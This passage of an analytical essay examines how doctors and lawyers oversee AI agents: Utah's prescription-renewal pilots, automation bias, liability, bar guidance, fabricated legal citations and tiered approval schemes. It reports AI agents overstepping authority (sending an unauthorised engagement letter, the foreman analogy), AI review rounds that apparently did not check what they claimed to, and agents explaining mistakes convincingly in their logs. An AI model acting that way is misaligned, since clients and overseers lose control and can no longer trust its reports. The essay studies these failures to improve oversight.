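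Whether Doctronic's system would meet the 95% threshold depends on how agreement is counted. It would fail on the first doctor's verdict (91%) and pass if either doctor's approval counted (97%). A regulator should choose the measure before seeing the results. The 95% should also be a minimum, since a system can agree with doctors on hundreds of easy cases and still disagree dangerously on a few others.

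The expansion also includes August AI, which will handle routine renewals, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercise plans. Neither had started by early October. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators would be involved. Federal law may still be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules on medical devices, and asked whether Nolla's system needed Food and Drug Administration approval.

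### Does a doctor's signature protect the patient?

Every stage before sampling relies on doctors noticing when the system is wrong. Automation bias could make them worse at this. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should raise doubt.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed training in the use of AI to work through written cases with diagnostic suggestions from a chatbot. Half the doctors got sound suggestions throughout. The other half got some suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors, and they scored 14 percentage points lower.

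These doctors knew that chatbots make mistakes, and they were free to ignore the advice. The result counts against any scheme that relies on training doctors to be sceptical. Both groups had AI and only the quality of its advice differed, so the result doesn't show that doctors do worse with AI than without it.

Zwaan and colleagues replied that the trial had shown the effect of ordinary misinformation. Doctors' scores may fall just as far when a wrong suggestion comes from a colleague or a textbook. This is a fair objection to the name "automation bias". To show that the machine made the difference, the trial would have needed another group who got the same wrong advice but believed a person had written it.

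The remedy depends on which account is right. If doctors trust machines too much, a warning about machines might help. If any plausible wrong statement misleads them, whatever its source, they need a way to judge the diagnosis for themselves, such as the original test results beside the suggestion, or the chance to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

Doctors also miss errors in text that an AI system has drafted for them to sign. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited.

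The last figure is more informative than how often doctors edit drafts in ordinary use, because the researchers knew these drafts were wrong. But the patients were simulated, and the doctors might have read more closely if they had been replying to real people.

The same weakness could do more lasting damage in medical notes than in messages, because an error in a note stays in the record. Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and writes the note, and Utah's slides for the board list this among the benefits already available when done well. Suppose the software writes that a patient "has no history of stomach bleeding" when the patient said the opposite, and the doctor signs the note between appointments. Two years later, an agent deciding whether to renew a blood thinner reads the note and has no reason to ask the patient again, because the statement is clear and a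 doctor signed it.

A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone checked each statement in a note. It would be better to have the doctor separately confirm the few facts that could seriously hurt the patient if wrong, such as allergies, doses and major diagnoses, checking each against the part of the recording it came from. Confirming every sentence this way would take longer than writing the note by hand, and doctors would soon stop reading.

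Reviewing renewals is the Utah reviewers' task, so they probably do better than the doctors answering messages. They asked for more information in 9% of the cases that the system would have approved, so they weren't approving everything, but it is unknown whether those were the right cases to question.

### The moral crumple zone

A signature can determine who takes the blame even when it fails to protect the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, even though they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

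One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because the autopilot normally did it. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion was about pilot error. Elish argues that the automation had helped put the pilots in a position where they were likely to fail, though she doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong.

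A doctor who must sign for an AI system's decision is also in a moral crumple zone if they will be held responsible for it but lack the information, time or real power to change it. Here is how Utah's phases compare.

| Phase | What a doctor sees | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every case, with the information the AI gathered | Refuse, or ask for more |
| Two | Every case, after the prescription has gone out | Contact the patient or pharmacy |
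| Three | One case in 10 or 20 | Nothing about the cases outside the sample |

In phase one, it is fair to hold a doctor who has enough time responsible for an obvious mistake, such as renewing a drug the patient reported an allergy to. It would be less fair to blame them for missing a kidney problem recorded only in a file they couldn't open. In phase three, at least nine out of ten renewals go out without a doctor reading them, yet the state requires a licensed physician's name on every one. The state says this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order".

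The agreement partly protects that physician, because the state's licensing division has promised not to discipline a doctor who is only the "named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is fair to the doctor, who did nothing except allow their name to be used. But naming a doctor protects the patient much less than the state's explanation implies, because the usual professional penalties for careless prescribing don't apply.

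Patients can still sue, and the state requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI system or to insure themselves. But it found that Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had upheld those terms, an injured patient might have had nobody to sue except the doctor named on the bottle. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now bars companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

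The company should bear the cost when the system makes a mistake that no doctor had a reasonable chance to stop, because it chose the model, decides when a doctor is consulted and earns money from each renewal. Doctors should answer for the cases they reviewed and for any treatment rules they wrote. If a hospital gives a doctor 200 drafts to sign in an hour, it should answer for that too, since 18 seconds isn't long enough to read one properly.

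The prescription could also record what the doctor did, with a line such as "Dr Lee reviewed this before it was issued" or "An AI system issued this under rules set by Dr Lee", so that the patient and pharmacist know whether a doctor reviewed it. Utah's pharmacists already see when a renewal comes from an AI system. If they could also see that no doctor had read it, they would know to check the blood thinners more carefully.

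## What must a lawyer review before an agent acts for a client?

A lawyer's client is in much the same position as a doctor's patient, except that an opponent may benefit from the lawyer's mistakes. Suppose a builder owes a carpenter $15,000, and the carpenter tells a lawyer in confidence that $9,000 would be enough. The firm's agent finds that figure in the file and includes it in a letter it sends to the builder. The lawyer can ask for the letter back and may be able to stop the builder from using it in court, but the builder now has little reason to offer more than $9,000.

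A bad court filing is often easier to repair than a missed deadline, which can end a good claim for ever. The California statute in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) normally gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct an improper filing before the other side can ask the court for a penalty. By the time the lawyer does so, though, the other side may have paid its own lawyer to answer the filing, and the judge may have relied on it. Too much review can also cause a missed deadline, for instance if a finished claim waits for a lawyer who is on holiday.

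### What the rules require

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers agents at the request of the state's supreme court. Lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal decisions, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings (the documents that set out each side's case) without "meaningful lawyer supervision" and review. A lawyer must approve every document before it goes to a court. An agent also must not send client information outside the firm on its own without safeguards and human review. The State Bar expects more supervision for agents that can do more alone.

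The guidance explains duties that lawyers already have. The State Bar also wants to add comments on AI to its Rules of Professional Conduct, and the drafts have become less strict about checking. Dent (2026), in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*, quotes a first version that would have made lawyers "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they used for a client. The June version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still requires professional judgement about all such output, but requires verification only for legal authorities such as cases and statutes. Lawyers wouldn't have to formally check every brainstorming list, but they would have to decide how closely to check facts, and factual errors can do just as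 much damage as wrong citations. California hasn't adopted either version, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments as open for comment again until 12 January 2027.

The legislature moved faster, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, it forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to tell the court when they have used it for a document. It also bars any citation that a responsible lawyer hasn't personally verified, whether an AI system or a colleague found it. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the statute defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". On its reading, firms built around AI can keep operating, but a lawyer must make real decisions at important points.

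An agent can also commit a lawyer to a client before the lawyer knows the client exists. *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), the Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-208, describes a hypothetical firm that gives an agent the goal of signing up a new client. The agent collects the person's details, decides an engagement letter would help, and sends one. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what they reasonably believe, and a person with an engagement letter could reasonably believe they have a lawyer. The firm might then be responsible for a deadline it doesn't know about. The Oregon State Bar therefore thinks it prudent for a lawyer to approve an agent's autonomous actions and review its conversations promptly.

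State bars disagree about what a lawyer using an AI agent must supervise. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, from the Washington State Bar Association's blog, reads the Oregon opinion as asking lawyers to supervise the company that provides the agent. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* treats the AI itself as a non-lawyer assistant, like a paralegal. A lawyer gets to know a paralegal by working with them, but has to judge a provider by its contracts, security and updates. Those checks won't show that the agent misread a particular client's invoice, so a lawyer probably has to supervise both the provider and the agent, and remains responsible for the work either way.

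### Protecting confidences before the agent starts

The Alabama guidance has a section headed "Input Is Disclosure". Many AI companies keep what users enter, especially in the free versions of their products, so a client's secret may leave the firm as soon as an agent opens the file. A permission prompt before the agent sends an email comes too late to prevent this.

The lawyer must therefore make the main decision about confidentiality at the start, by choosing the system and limiting what it can access. Under SB 574, only the lawyer and authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may access the private information that goes into the system. The details the statute protects include account numbers, other financial information, and the parties' addresses and phone numbers, so almost any debt claim will contain some. The Oregon State Bar adds that a provider may pass data to other companies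 whose software it uses, and that the lawyer should ask about those companies too.

An agent with access to every client's file may also include information from one case in another. Connecting it only to the carpenter's file prevents this. But the agent needs that file to write to the builder and could still include the $9,000 figure, so someone has to read the letter before it goes out.

### How much checking does a familiar tool need?

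The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when the tool was designed for legal work or the task is narrow, such as generating ideas, particularly when experience gives the lawyer good reason to rely on the results. Under the opinion, a lawyer who has many contracts to summarise may also not need to read them all if the lawyer tests the AI on some of them and finds the summaries accurate.

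National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) argues that this advice is dangerous, especially for legal research. The opinion itself says that AI tools change quickly, so last month's good results may have come from a model the provider has since replaced. The opinion also cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Today's tools are surely better than those, which date from 2024 or earlier, but the tools in the study were specialist legal products, the kind the opinion suggests might need less checking.

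Arithmetic supports the critic on citations. A lawyer who has looked up 300 of a tool's citations and found them all genuine can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are fake. If the true rate were 1%, a brief with 60 citations would still have a 45% chance of containing at least one fake. Many lawyers who say a tool has never invented a case for them won't have looked up close to 300.

For other work, the American Bar Association's approach makes more sense. A lawyer can dismiss a bad idea on a list of possible arguments after a minute's thought. For the contracts, whether testing a sample is enough depends on what the client wants to know. If 50 test summaries are all correct, the error rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean more than 100 wrong summaries in a set of 2,000. That accuracy is good enough to estimate how many leases expire next year, but not to find the one clause that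 lets a landlord cancel a merger client's most valuable lease. The critic also accepts that checking should depend on risk, so the disagreement is about whether a lawyer's own experience should count. For citations it should count for very little, because looking one up takes so little effort.

### Why do lawyers skip a check they know about?

Lawyers have had a clear warning since 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two of them for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such inventions, including one in which a Canadian lawyer had relied on a British Columbia statute that doesn't exist. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according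 to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

New cases are becoming less common. The database gained 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered. The database includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, so the true number must be higher.

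Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, not lawyers. Of the 3,609 errors in the analysis, 53% were cases that don't exist, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Looking up a citation catches nonexistent cases within a minute or two, and Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) describes free tools for doing so. To catch the other errors, someone has to read the case.

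Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer did neither. In June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. The judge demanded an explanation, and his reply contained another false citation. She warned him that new technology didn't excuse him from checking, but he then filed another brief citing another invented case. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in legal fees and costs.

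Looking up all 60 cases at two minutes each would have taken a lawyer two hours, which costs $600 at $300 an hour. Fourteen of the cases were fake, so the check would have saved money if each fake had cost as little as $43.

The lawyer never checked the citations himself, but he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and may have thought that was enough. If each round had independently caught just half of the fake cases, one in eight would have survived all three, and the brief would have needed 112 fakes at the start to end up with 14. It cited only 60 cases in total, so the rounds can't have worked as three separate checks. Either the AI made the same mistake each time or it never looked the cases up.

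That doesn't explain why he carried on after the judge's warning. Part of the reason may be that checking takes the lawyer's time now, while much of the loss from skipping it falls on the client later. Alabama lets lawyers bill for the time they spend reviewing AI's work, so a lawyer on an hourly rate loses little by checking, but one who charges a flat fee gives up some profit with every hour of review. In California, a court can't fine a client for a lawyer's unverified citations, which is fair to the client, but the most damaging penalty in *Flycatcher* wasn't a fine.

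Better models could make this check harder to keep up, because a lawyer who has looked up 500 genuine cases in a row won't be very alert for the next one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida is changing its court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, but a tired lawyer can sign that without checking. Software that searches for every citation and blocks the filing until it finds them all would be more reliable for this check. The lawyer could then spend the two hours reading the cases to see whether they support the argument, which SB 574 probably requires anyway.

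### Approve each step, or set limits in advance?

Lawyers already review other people's work before it leaves the office, and there is a good argument for treating an agent's work the same way. Whether a sentence does harm often depends on the case. "We would be happy to discuss payment by instalments" is harmless in most letters, but it concedes a lot if the client needs the whole sum by Friday to pay staff. Nobody could write a rule in advance that covered every such sentence, but a lawyer who knows the client would notice this one.

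The opposing view is that a lawyer who has to approve everything will soon stop checking what they approve. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), apparently by the legal software company Filevine, compares an agent to a building foreman told to pour the foundation by Friday. The concrete can't arrive until Monday, so the foreman hires a new crew at a 50% premium without asking. The instructions were fine, but nobody had limited what the foreman could spend. The article argues that lawyers should be "at the helm", deciding beforehand what an agent may do, and sorts tasks into three colours.

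| Colour | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Filing documents, basic scheduling, sending new enquiries to the right person | Act alone |
| Yellow | Research memos, medical timelines, letters demanding payment | Draft, with a link from every claim to its source, for a lawyer to check |
| Red | Final settlement talks, court appearances, decisions that could end a case | Nothing on its own |

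Limiting an agent's access can protect a client even when the lawyer is careless. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a lawyer who let other people use his court login to file papers that he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. One filing still contained an AI system's offer of a "more coherent version of the text". The court penalised him and his client jointly and referred him to its grievance committee. An agent could have done the same thing much faster, but only if it had a login.

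But the colour groups are too crude in places. Filevine's article puts intake in the green group on the grounds that it involves no legal judgement, but in Oregon's example an agent accidentally takes on a client during intake. Creating a folder for a new enquiry is safe, but sending the person a welcome letter may not be. The article also relies heavily on logs of an agent's reasoning. A link to the invoice is better evidence, because a mistaken agent can explain its mistake convincingly.

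The two approaches are more similar than they sound. Even under the "at the helm" approach, a person must click to release any email to the client, the opponent or the court. The Alabama State Bar asks for both a documented human checkpoint before an agent takes any action and a written list of what the agent may do alone. Taken literally, the checkpoint requirement would leave the list empty. The requirement makes more sense if "any action" means any action that affects someone outside the firm.

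Fewer reviews also leave more time for each. If an agent takes 200 actions in a case and a lawyer reviews each for 30 seconds, the review takes 100 minutes. In the same time, the lawyer could do five 20-minute reviews, each long enough to read a letter and compare it with the file. Lawyers are also likely to find more to object to when they see the whole piece of work, as with programmers who review a plan instead of individual permission prompts.

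### A debt claim from intake to filing

Suppose the builder ordered kitchen cabinets from the carpenter, received them and hasn't paid. The carpenter goes to a California firm that uses an agent, and the case will go to an ordinary civil court. The firm might divide the approvals as follows.

| What the agent does | Does a lawyer approve it first? | Does the client consent first? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Takes down the facts through the firm's website | No, but a lawyer reads the conversation soon afterwards | No |
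| 2. Searches the firm's records for conflicts of interest | Only if there is a possible match | No |
| 3. Sends an engagement letter that sets the fee and explains the use of AI | Yes | Yes, by signing it |
| 4. Sorts the invoices and messages into a timeline | No | No |
| 5. Works out the last day for suing and enters it in the calendar | Yes | No |
| 6. Sends the builder a letter demanding payment | Yes | Yes, to the amount and any offer |
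| 7. Answers the builder's offer of $11,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Files the complaint that starts the case | Yes, after checking every fact and citation | Yes, to suing and to the facts |
| 9. Saves the court's receipt and sets reminders | No | No |

The agent can do steps 1 and 2 without approval if it says that it is an AI system, gives no advice and promises nothing. A lawyer still needs to read the conversation that day, because the carpenter may already think the firm has taken the case. The carpenter may also be too distressed to make a sensible decision about hiring a lawyer, and the Oregon State Bar notes that a chatbot could miss this. Even if the firm turns the case down, it should keep the carpenter's name in its conflicts system, because what it has learned could stop it from acting for the builder.

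Step 5 is one of the most dangerous in the table, even though it looks like routine scheduling. If the agent counts from the wrong invoice, the firm could sue a month late and lose the whole claim. Confirming the date once protects every reminder that depends on it. The agent should also ask for approval of the complaint several weeks before the deadline, so that a lawyer's holiday doesn't cause the firm to miss it.

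At step 7 the lawyer can explain that a trial might bring in the full $15,000 or nothing, but the carpenter decides. "Get what you can" isn't consent to accept $11,000. The carpenter might take it to avoid a trial, or refuse because the builder has done this before, and neither the lawyer nor the agent can tell which from the file. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise cover the client's authority and the verification of AI's work under separate headings.

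The carpenter's consent can't replace the lawyer's check of a citation either, because the judge and the builder will also rely on it. The carpenter may accept some risk to their own secrets once the lawyer has explained it, just as someone who owns a laptop may decide to risk their own files.

A simple complaint about unpaid cabinets may not cite any cases, so mistakes are more likely to be about facts. Suppose the agent adds up the invoices and claims $15,000, but the builder once paid $2,000 in cash. The lawyer might read every document in the file without learning about that payment, but the carpenter would know about it. The lawyer should therefore ask the carpenter to confirm a short list of facts before approving the final version. The filing system should then accept only that version, so that the agent can't change it afterwards.

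### When a lawyer costs more than the debt

The lawyer has five main reviews, at steps 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If they take 100 minutes altogether, they cost $500 at $300 an hour. That is reasonable for a $15,000 debt but would use up most of a $600 one, so the carpenter with the smaller debt would either give up or ask a general chatbot for help, with no lawyer checking anything. Hicks notes that many people who represent themselves use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

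In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator looked at how the firm would check its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and it can't propose case law, because the regulator considered that high-risk for a language model. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work. Philip Young, a co-founder, said at the launch that he would check everything the system produced at first and only a sample later.

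The ban on case law makes the client's approval a more useful check, because it leaves mostly facts that the client can judge. A shop owner can tell whether a customer owes £600 and whether the letter has the right date, but probably can't tell whether a precedent is genuine. The ban doesn't help with other legal mistakes, such as suing a company's director for money the company owes.

In California, checking a sample of court documents wouldn't be enough, because the State Bar requires a lawyer to approve each one. That protects against naming the wrong defendant, but it also adds the cost of a lawyer's time to every claim. For an undisputed £600 invoice, it may well be better value to have the client approve the claim and a lawyer check a good sample of such claims, provided the firm pays for its own errors. If the customer replies that the goods were faulty, the claim is no longer routine,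 and a solicitor should read the file before the agent answers.
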